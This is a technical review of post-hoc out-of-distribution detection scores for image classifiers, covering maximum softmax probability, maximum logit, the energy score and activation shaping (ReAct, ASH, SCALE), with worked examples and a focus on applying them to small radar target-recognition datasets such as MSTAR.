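# Feature-space and energy-based scores for out-of-distribution detection, on natural images and on small sensor datasets

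## What an out-of-distribution score measures and where it is read from

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a trained classifier belongs to none of the classes in the training data. An image classifier cannot do this on its own, because it assigns one of its known classes to every image. An out-of-distribution score is a number, computed from the values inside the network, that should be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The user picks a threshold and rejects any input that scores below it.

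Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a radar image classifier on five military vehicles (a howitzer, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car and two wheeled personnel carriers). They then tested it on those five and five more, including the T72 tank. The network had only five outputs, so it labelled every T72 as one of the vehicles it was trained on. The probability it gave to its chosen label tended to be lower for the unknown vehicles, and one cut-off separated known from unknown fairly well. When Lee and Kim swapped the two groups and trained the same network design on the second five, the best cut-off hardly moved, but the separation became much worse. Even the good result is a little optimistic, because they chose the cut-off using test images of the unknown vehicles, which an operator would not have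 in advance.

### From the image to the label

Most of a classifier's layers turn the image into a list of d numbers, the penultimate feature h. The last layer is a linear map. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row per class, and adds a vector b:

z = Wh + b

Each entry z_c is the logit of class c, an unnormalised number that can be large, small or negative. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

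p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax denominator sums over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one, leaving no probability for an input that belongs to none of them.

A score can use the logits or the probabilities computed from them. It can also alter h, pass the altered feature through the last layer and use the new logits, or it can compare h directly with the features of the training images. The choice matters because the last layer compresses h heavily. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) studies radar images of three classes of ship, using features of 384 to 2,048 numbers, depending on the network. A score on the logits there uses three numbers, while a score on the features uses hundreds or thousands, many of which may have nothing to do with ships.

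All the scores covered here are post hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights or labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *OpenOOD*, a test suite that compares many detectors on the same terms, that this also makes the scores largely independent of the network's architecture and training loss. Users can therefore add such a score to a classifier that is already in service.

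### Two baselines

The simplest score is the probability that Lee and Kim plotted, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_c p_c

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class, as an out-of-distribution score. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Yet a random digit still had a higher MSP than a random noise image about 90% of the time. An MSP value therefore means little alone and is useful only when compared with the values that familiar images get.

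The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a familiar image gives the five logits 9, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and an unfamiliar one gives 3, −3, −4, −5 and −5, each lower by 6. Subtracting a constant from all the logits doesn't change the softmax, so both images have an MSP of 99.6%. The MSP measures how far the best class leads the other known classes, so an unknown object can score high by resembling one known class much more than the rest. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measures this problem on photographs of bird species. A classifier built on a strong pretrained network accepted 16.3% of the unknown birds overall, but 44.2% of those to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9. Better features raised accuracy on the known birds without removing these confident errors.

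The maximum logit keeps the overall level that the softmax throws away:

MaxLogit(x) = max_c z_c

The maximum logit is 9 for the first list above and 3 for the second. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, introduced it for a different reason, the number of classes. With a thousand categories, many of them near-duplicates, the softmax spreads its probability over several similar classes, so even an ordinary image gets a low MSP. On a 365-class set of scene photographs, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC (a measure of separation, explained below) from 76.0% to 85.8%. On ten-class photographs the gain was 0.14 points. The original argument for the maximum logit is therefore weak for a classifier with five or ten outputs, although the softmax can still split probability between two very similar vehicles among the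 known classes.

### Near and far unknowns

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to a known class. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). In this report, OOD inputs are mostly objects of a class absent from training. Known objects under new conditions are harder to categorise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts them as ID, so a detector that rejects a blurred image of a dog has made a mistake. That is reasonable if the classifier still recognises the dog, but radar classifiers often fail to recognise known objects under new conditions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on vehicles in two simple scenes and measured 96.8% accuracy on further images from those scenes, but only 22.8% on the same types of vehicle in three cluttered scenes, where rejecting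 the image would usually have been the right decision.

Unknown inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Yang and colleagues call them near OOD when only the class changes and far OOD when the general look of the image changes too. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, photographs of other everyday objects are near, while handwritten digits and surface textures are far. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues found its classes too varied to divide the unknown sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors handled them, which means that "near" on ImageNet partly reflects what was difficult for detectors in 2023.

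In radar experiments, the near unknowns are usually images from a held-out class, one of the known classes that the experimenter leaves out of training. Many papers call this set-up open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe that field as training on some classes of a dataset and testing on all of them, and Yang and colleagues think it differs from out-of-distribution detection only in test protocol. Scarce training data seem to hurt detection most when the unknowns are close to the known classes. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reports tests in which seven of ten vehicle types, drawn at random, were the known classes. As the number of training images per class grew, detection of the other three types improved significantly,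 while detection of other kinds of unknown, including synthetic radar images of different vehicles, stayed about the same.

### Grading a score

Two measures recur in nearly every comparison of scores. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) fixes a threshold first. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as the share of OOD inputs that pass as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Ten invented scores are enough to compute both:

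| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Six ID | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 7.0, 6.2, 3.9 |
| Four OOD | 6.6, 5.0, 4.1, 2.3 |

The AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one ID image and one OOD image in which the ID image has the higher score. There are 24 pairs here. The top four ID images score higher than all four OOD images, which accounts for 16 pairs. The ID image at 6.2 scores higher than three OOD images and the one at 3.9 scores higher than one, so the total is 20 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 83%.

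The FPR95 threshold has to accept at least 95% of the ID images, which is 5.7 of the six, so it accepts all six and drops to 3.9, the lowest ID score. Three of the four unknowns score higher than 3.9, so the FPR95 is 75%. If the lowest-scoring ID image scored 6.0 instead and all other scores stayed the same, the AUROC would rise to 92% and the FPR95 would fall to 25%. With 100 ID images, a single image matters less, but the sixth-lowest score still sets the threshold, so on small datasets the FPR95 depends on a few unusual images.

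Papers differ on which class is positive and what a high score means. Liang and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, treat ID as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive and use high scores for unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that reversing both the sign and the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged. The FPR95, however, becomes the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold detects 95% of OOD inputs. In the original toy list, detecting all four OOD inputs means rejecting everything that scores up to 6.6. This rejects two of the six ID images, giving an FPR95 of 33%, compared with 75% under the other convention. In this report, a higher score always means more in-distribution, and the FPR95 is always the share of OOD inputs accepted.

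Neither measure depends on how common unknowns are. If ten of 1,000 images are unknown, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images will wrongly reject about 50 of them. Even if it also rejects all ten unknowns, about five in six rejections will be false alarms.

### How target-recognition data differ from photographs

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from reflected microwaves, usually from an aircraft or a satellite, and works at night and through cloud. Awais and colleagues list its uses as including ship traffic monitoring, surveillance for illegal fishing, and support for search and rescue. Sonar forms images from reflected sound and serves a similar purpose under water, where light does not carry far. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is the most common test set for recognising vehicles in SAR images. It is a collection of airborne radar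 images of ten military vehicle types, which two United States defence agencies released in the 1990s. Lee and Kim's ten vehicles come from it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

These datasets are small, partly because the data are sensitive, expensive to collect, and need an expert to label. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, give the MSTAR counts for each vehicle type. Eight of the ten types have between 233 and 299 training images, and the other two have nearly 700 each because they appear in three variants. The table compares those counts with counts for two collections of photographs, for the two ship datasets that Awais and colleagues used, and for a small aircraft dataset that Liu and colleagues list.

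| Dataset | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,200 for training |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 for training |
| MSTAR | 10 | 233 to 698 for training |
| FUSARShip (three classes) | 3 | 148 to 1,693 in all |
| OpenSARShip (three classes) | 3 | 139 to 5,303 in all |
| MATD (aircraft) | 2 | 144 in all, both classes together |

Larger datasets are appearing. Liu and colleagues' own collection covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Its stated size is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

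MSTAR images also differ from natural images. Each has one grey channel and is typically 128 by 128 pixels, with each pixel covering about a foot of ground. Speckle, the grain that arises when radar echoes interfere, covers both the vehicle and the ground around it. Lee and Kim argue that noise and clutter of this kind make different targets look alike. Many of the unknown targets would resemble the known classes even in a clean image, because MSTAR includes two Soviet tanks, the T62 and the T72, and two successive models of the same personnel carrier.

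The ground around the vehicle may also affect the score. Networks reach about 99% accuracy on MSTAR, but when Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, vehicle included, a network trained and tested on the remaining border still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Evidently the background differs between classes in ways that carry over from the training images to the test images. Shaya did not test any out-of-distribution score, but if h encodes the ground as well as the vehicle, a score computed from h may depend partly on the ground. It could then flag an unknown vehicle because of where it was parked, or accept one because the ground around it resembled the ground in the training images.

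Four kinds of score are candidates for such data. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Activation shaping (ReAct, ASH and SCALE) clips, prunes or rescales h before the last layer computes the logits, and is usually followed by the energy score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the nearest class mean, in units of the spread of the training features in each direction. The nearest-neighbour distance measures how far h lies from its k-th closest training feature and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Most of the evidence on which score works best comes from photographs, with plenty of images per class and often hundreds of classes. The same ranking may not hold for ten classes or fewer, with a few hundred grey, speckled images of each and unknowns that look much like the targets in the training set.

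## Computing the energy score from the logits

The maximum logit keeps the overall level of the logits but uses only the largest one. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, which uses all of them.

### From the Gibbs distribution to the score

The name comes from statistical physics. An energy-based model assigns every pair of an input x and a label y a number E(x, y), its energy, which is low when the two fit together. The Gibbs distribution turns these energies into probabilities:

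p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ_j exp(−E(x, j)/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the label with the lowest energy. The Helmholtz free energy of x is −T times the logarithm of the denominator:

E(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(−E(x, j)/T)

A softmax with every logit divided by T has the same form as the Gibbs distribution:

p(y | x) = exp(z_y/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The two match if E(x, y) = −z_y. Substituting this into the free energy and reversing the sign, so that familiar inputs score higher, gives the energy score:

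S(x) = T log Σ_c exp(z_c/T)

Adding any number that depends only on the input x to all of its energies leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax alone does not determine the free energy. Liu and colleagues choose to set that number to zero.

With T = 1, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) give the same softmax probabilities, about 0.9995 for the top class, because the second set is the first with 6 subtracted from every logit. Their energy scores differ, at about 10.0 and 4.0. Liu and colleagues give a real example using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while a photograph of a house number had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11.

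### The other logits and the temperature

At T = 1 the energy score is close to the maximum logit. Let r be the sum of exp(z_j − z_max) over all classes except the top one. Then:

S = z_max + log(1 + r)

log MSP = −log(1 + r)

High logits for the other classes therefore raise the energy score and lower the MSP. An image with logits (4, 4, 4) has an energy score of 5.1, slightly above the 5.0 of an image with logits (5, −5, −5), although their MSPs are 33% and 99.99%. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.6 for five classes and 6.9 for a thousand. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) uses this algebra to compare the scores on several image classifiers. The MSP did best on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer, so whether the other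 logits help depends on the network.

The temperature T controls how much the logits below the maximum affect the energy score. As T approaches zero, the score approaches the maximum logit. As T grows, the score approaches the average logit plus a constant, and the gap between the largest logit and the rest stops affecting it. For example, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 4) have the same average, and their energy scores differ by about 4.4 at T = 1 but by less than 0.01 at T = 1,000.

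Liang and colleagues found that a high temperature improves the softmax score. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 on their CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score's FPR95 got worse, so they recommended T = 1, which removes the need to tune the temperature. *CATCHFed* (2025) describes T = 1 as the general setting, and all values below use it.

### Does the energy follow the density of the data?

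Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to interpret the logits of any classifier as a probability model of the images themselves. Define the joint density of an image and a label as exp(z_y)/Z, where Z makes the total over all possible images and labels equal to one. Summing over the labels gives:

log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

Nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z for images, but Z is the same for every input to a fixed network, so it does not affect how the inputs rank. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call the energy score "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs.

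But this p(x) is the density the network defines, which need not match the density of the data. The cross-entropy loss for an image with label y is −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits raises S by that amount and leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount can differ from image to image. For instance, subtracting S(x) from every logit of x gives a classifier with the same probabilities and loss, but with an energy score of zero for every input. Grathwohl and colleagues point out this freedom, and they added a separate training term for log p(x).

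Ordinary training limits how much the logits of different images can differ by a shared constant. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to an image's logits sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the updates to the rows of W also sum to zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then shrinks the sum of the initial rows. As a result, the logits of every image have nearly the same total, which rules out pairs such as (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5), where every logit differs by 6. With two classes, it also makes the energy score and the MSP rank all images identically. However, a fixed total has no connection with the density of the data.

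*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the data come from Gaussian classes of equal size and spread, and a linear classifier outputs exactly the right class probabilities. For two one-dimensional classes with means 2 and −2 and variance 1, the classifier's logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2.

| Input x | Log density, up to a constant | Energy score |
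|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the classes | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2, the mean of one class | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 6, four standard deviations beyond that mean | −8.0 | 10.0 |

The least likely of the three inputs gets the highest score. The last layer of a neural network is also linear, with the feature vector h in place of x, so a feature vector far out in the direction of one class can get a high energy score no matter how far it is from the training features.

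Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless raises the score of the training images. Their gradient partly supports this. If one gradient step acts directly on the logits of an image labelled y, S changes in proportion to p_y − Σ_j p_j², which is never negative when y is the most probable class. But the change approaches zero as p_y approaches one, and the loss has no term that lowers the score of images outside the training set.

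Experiments also provide evidence against density as the explanation. Grathwohl and colleagues' network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the density term, reached an AUROC of 67% against both house numbers and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 other classes) when using its density as the score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary classifier with the energy score reached 91% against house numbers and 87% against CIFAR-100. The networks differ in other ways, but if the energy score worked by estimating density, we would expect the network trained with the density term to do better.

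Even the true density might be a poor score. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that it ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier would when separating the training data from uniform random noise, a task that has little to do with recognising that a photograph shows an object outside the training classes.

### Feature magnitude and familiarity

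A better defence of the energy score is that trained networks tend to give familiar images larger features, and therefore larger logits. The logit of class c is

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c + b_c

where w_c is the row of W for that class, θ_c is its angle to h, and ‖·‖ denotes length. Once h points clearly towards the right class, making it longer reduces the cross-entropy further, so training lengthens the features of the training images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this explanation, and warns that unfamiliar images can activate the network's filters too.

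According to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, networks detect unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features and hardly at all by the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports this hypothesis with tests on small images. If the hypothesis is right, the energy score should have most trouble with an unknown vehicle that has the same hull, wheels and outline as a known one, because few familiar features are missing.

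In several experiments, known images had larger features than unknown ones, as expected. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found this difference after projecting features into two dimensions, both for CIFAR-10 and for a set of bird photographs. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit, which depends on magnitude, did modestly better than the MSP, averaging an AUROC of 94.4% over six sets of unknowns against 93.4%. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, spread and maximum of the activations are all higher for known images in most feature dimensions.

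*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that features in the later layers generally shrink as inputs move away from the training data, but grow when the change is impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Speckle also scatters bright and dark pixels across an image, so a noisier radar image might get a larger feature without being more like the training data. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural photographs from NINCO, a set of unknowns for ImageNet classifiers, tend to have larger features than the ImageNet images.

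The value of magnitude also seems to vary with the dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) removes almost all of the magnitude on CIFAR-10, where large magnitudes mainly add overconfident noise, but keeps most of it on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' explanation of their CIFAR-10 results. Users cannot assume that magnitude will help on a new dataset.

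*TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits than others on known images, even when the evidence in a particular image is no stronger. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit, measured on known images, before computing the energy. Uneven class sizes, as in the ship datasets, could plausibly produce these differences.

### Results without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the score on WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages, in per cent, over six sets of unknown images, including textures, house numbers and scenes. The last two rows are for networks that were also trained on outliers. Outlier exposure, an earlier method, trains the network to spread its softmax probability evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier.

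| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0 | 90.9 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| Energy score | 33.0 | 91.9 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 | 98.3 | 58.1 | 85.2 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 | 98.9 | 47.6 | 88.5 |

The energy score became known for reducing FPR95 by 18 points on CIFAR-10, but it raised AUROC by only one point. When the out-of-distribution images were textures, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

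The gain in FPR95 did not carry over to a different network. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports averages over three runs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The MSP accepted 37.2% of the unknowns and the energy score 48.2%, although their AUROCs were almost equal, at 89.8% and 90.0%. The choice of unknowns does not seem to explain the reversal, because the energy score had the worse FPR95 even on textures, house numbers and scenes, where it had the better one in 2020. On CIFAR-100, the energy score's FPR95 was still slightly lower than the MSP's, at 56.3% against 57.4%.

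### Fine-tuning with outliers

Liu and colleagues also proposed an optional second stage of training, which makes the method no longer post hoc. It needs a set of unlabelled outliers, images that belong to none of the known classes, and it adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

λ · ( mean over training images of max(0, a − S(x))² + mean over outliers of max(0, S(x) − b)² )

These squared hinge terms are zero until a score crosses its margin. On CIFAR-10 the margins were a = 23 and b = 5. A training image that scores 20 adds a penalty of 9, an outlier that scores 7 adds 4, and an outlier that scores 4 adds nothing. The paper states the margins as energies, −23 and −5, and its main text appears to swap the candidate values for the two. The weight λ was 0.1, and the extra training took ten passes through the data. Liu and colleagues ran it with one random seed.

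Unlike the cross-entropy, these penalties change when all the logits shift together, so they fix the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate that, for an ideal network with the CIFAR-10 margins, the energy score would be 5 + 18q, where q is the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the outlier set. Fine-tuning therefore turns the energy score into a classifier between the training images and one collection of outliers, and its usefulness depends on how well that collection represents the unknown inputs the network later receives.

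For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection scraped from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. Outlier exposure uses the same kind of data, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of its success on small benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the test unknowns. It struggled on larger benchmarks, where they found it hard to collect outliers that cover the possible unknowns.

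A smaller outlier set can be enough when it suits the test. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of apple leaves in five classes (four diseases and healthy). Against photographs of flowers, the energy score without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 40.4% and the MSP 41.5%, both worse than guessing. Fine-tuning with 1,600 outlier photographs raised the energy score's AUROC to 95.2% and lowered balanced accuracy on the leaves from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah set the margins at the median energies of held-out leaves and held-out outliers, and found that too high a learning rate broke the margins at once and prevented any gap from forming. All the unknowns in this test were flowers, cars or textures, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would catch a leaf disease absent from training.

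Wu and colleagues changed both the loss and the outliers. They point out that Z is constant only while the network is fixed. It fluctuates widely during fine-tuning, so lowering the energy of the training images does not necessarily raise their density. Their loss depends only on the difference in energy between a training image and an outlier, so log Z cancels. As outliers, they use training images altered by rotation, blurring, added noise, edge filtering, or cutting out or shuffling patches, so they need no outside collection.

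This reduced the average FPR95 from 48.2% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.3% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100. But when CIFAR-100 was the known set and CIFAR-10 the unknown set, one of the closest pairs in the comparison, the FPR95 rose from 59.2% to 69.9%.

Photographs would be poor outliers for a radar classifier, because the network could avoid the penalties by learning to tell radar images from photographs, without learning anything about unknown tanks. Transformed radar images are easier to obtain, but blur and noise also occur in genuine images of known vehicles. Training the network to treat blur and noise as signs of an outlier could make it reject those vehicles in poor conditions. If the user has radar images of other vehicles, those would be the most relevant outliers.

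## Clipping and rescaling activations before scoring: ReAct, ASH and SCALE

Each entry of the feature h, called an activation, is the output of one unit of the network. Every activation can affect the energy score, so a few very large ones can give an unknown image a high score. The three best-known forms of activation shaping deal with this in ways that look contradictory. ReAct lowers the largest activations, ASH removes the smallest and usually amplifies the rest, and SCALE multiplies all of them by a factor that differs from image to image.

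### ReAct

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) compared the activations of known and unknown images in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet images, every unit had nearly the same average activation. For iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, the averages varied far more between units, and a few were very high. Those few units can raise a logit, and with it the energy score, when the other units give little support to any class.

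ReAct caps every activation at a constant c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

The last layer then computes the logits from h̄, and the energy score follows as usual. Take a network with three units and two classes, with weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), no bias, and c = 1:

| | Unknown image | Known image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature h | (0.5, 0.8, 6.0) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.95) |
| Logits | 6.5 and 0.8 | 1.85 and 0.2 |
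| Energy score | 6.50 | 2.03 |
| Clipped feature | (0.5, 0.8, 1.0) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.95) |
| Logits after clipping | 1.5 and 0.8 | 1.85 and 0.2 |
| Energy score after clipping | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The third unit contributes 6.0 to the unknown image's top logit of 6.5. Clipping removes most of that contribution and does not affect the known image, so the known image now correctly scores higher than the unknown one.

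On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, ReAct reduced the energy score's average FPR95 over four sets of unknown photographs from 58.4% to 31.4% and raised the AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. The gain was smaller with fewer classes. Sun and colleagues also tested ReAct on two ResNet-18s, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on CIFAR-10, using the same six sets of unknowns for both. ReAct raised the AUROC by 4.7 points with 100 classes and by 0.7 points with ten.

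In a theoretical argument, Sun and colleagues model known activations as a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero, and unknown activations as a similar distribution with a longer upper tail. Under this model, clipping lowers the average unknown activation more than the average known one. To extend this result to the logits, they assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. This matters because a spike multiplied by a negative weight lowers the logit, so clipping it would raise the score.

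Sun and colleagues note that adding a positive constant to every entry of W satisfies the assumption without changing the class probabilities. But this changes the energy score, because it adds a multiple of the summed activations to every logit. The assumption is also unlikely to hold in an ordinary network. As the previous section explained, training tends to make the rows of W sum to nearly zero, so the weight totals of the classes cannot all be clearly positive. Their experiments do not depend on the assumption and are the better reason to use ReAct.

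### The clipping level

Sun and colleagues used one value of c for all units and set it at the p-th percentile of the activations on known images. If p = 90, 90% of those activations lie below c. The table shows how the choice of p affected the ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Percentile p | c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.4 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
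| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6 | 90.5 | 75.1 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4 | 92.4 | 74.8 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4 | 93.0 | 73.8 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 1.2 |

Setting c too low hurt detection much more than setting it too high. Raising c from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced AUROC by about half a point, while lowering it to 0.5 reduced AUROC by 19 points and made the score worse than with no clipping. The user can easily avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the label from the original logits and using the clipped ones only for the score.

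Sun and colleagues chose p without using real unknown images. They tried seven percentiles on images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is an independent random number, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95.

### A possible cause of the spikes

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes many of the spikes. This operation, common in convolutional networks, subtracts a mean from each unit's value and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated from the training data. Unknown images can produce values with a different mean and spread, so the same normalisation can leave some of them much too high.

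To test this, they recomputed the means and standard deviations on a batch of iNaturalist images. The spikes disappeared, and the AUROC against iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. An operator could not do this in practice, because it requires knowing in advance that every image in the batch shows an unknown object. The 99.6% may also be too high, since the known and unknown images were corrected differently and the score could partly reflect that difference.

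Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Two networks with other kinds of normalisation also had more erratic activations on unknown images, and ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% for one and from 50.3% to 26.8% for the other.

### ASH

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from the idea that large networks represent an image in more detail than classification needs. Their method, ASH, finds a percentile of the activations within a single image and sets everything below it to zero. Three versions treat the remaining activations differently:

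- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, which is the sum of the original activations divided by the number that remain.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum before pruning and s₂ the sum after it.

Suppose h = (4, 3, 2, 1) and ASH keeps the two largest values. ASH-P gives (4, 3, 0, 0) and ASH-B gives (5, 5, 0, 0). ASH-S multiplies the kept values by exp(10/7), about 4.17, which gives (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0). ASH computes its threshold from each image, so it needs no statistics from the training data, but someone still has to choose the percentile.

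On the ResNet-50 and the four unknown sets that Sun and colleagues used, ASH-P reached an AUROC of 89.0% after removing 60% of the activations. ASH-B and ASH-S both reached 95.1%, after removing 65% and 90% respectively. Pruning alone therefore helped a little, and changing the remaining values helped much more.

### SCALE

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, analysed the two steps of ASH-S separately and concluded that only the second one is useful. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor but keeps all the activations:

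h′ = exp(r) · h, with r = Q / Q_p

Here Q is the sum of all the activations and Q_p is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. Two features with the same total show what r measures, if Q_p counts only the top activation of the four (one of the tied 3s in the first case):

| Feature h | Q | Q_p | r | Factor exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 2, 2) | 10 | 3 | 3.33 | 28 |
| (8, 1, 1, 0) | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

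Doubling every activation leaves r unchanged, so r depends on how evenly the activation is spread over the units, not on the total. The even feature gets a factor eight times larger. This resolves much of the apparent contradiction with ReAct, because both methods put spiky features at a disadvantage, ReAct by clipping the spike and SCALE by amplifying features without one.

SCALE does not always correct a large spike, though. In the ReAct example above, if Q_p includes only the largest of the three activations, the scaling factor is 3.4 for the unknown image and 8.7 for the known one. This raises their energy scores from 6.50 and 2.03 to 21.9 and 16.0. The scores are now proportionally closer, but the unknown image still wrongly scores higher.

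In their argument against pruning, Xu and colleagues assume that the activations of known and unknown images follow two rectified Gaussians, meaning Gaussians whose negative values a rectified linear unit (ReLU) has set to zero, as happens in most convolutional networks. They also assume that, before the ReLU, the mean divided by the standard deviation is higher for known images. From these assumptions, they show that, for some range of percentiles, the top activations make up a smaller share of the total in known images than in unknown ones.

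Suppose pruning keeps 50% of the total activation for a known image and 60% for an unknown one. Pruning then lowers the known image's score more, which is the opposite of what detection needs. Rescaling multiplies by the exponential of the inverse of this share, which is exp(1/0.5), or 7.4, for the known image and exp(1/0.6), or 5.3, for the unknown one. This widens the gap between their scores.

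The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is weak. Xu and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each image and treated average p-values above 0.05 as support for it. The averages ranged from 0.08 for iNaturalist to 0.30 for ImageNet. If the activations were Gaussian, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5.

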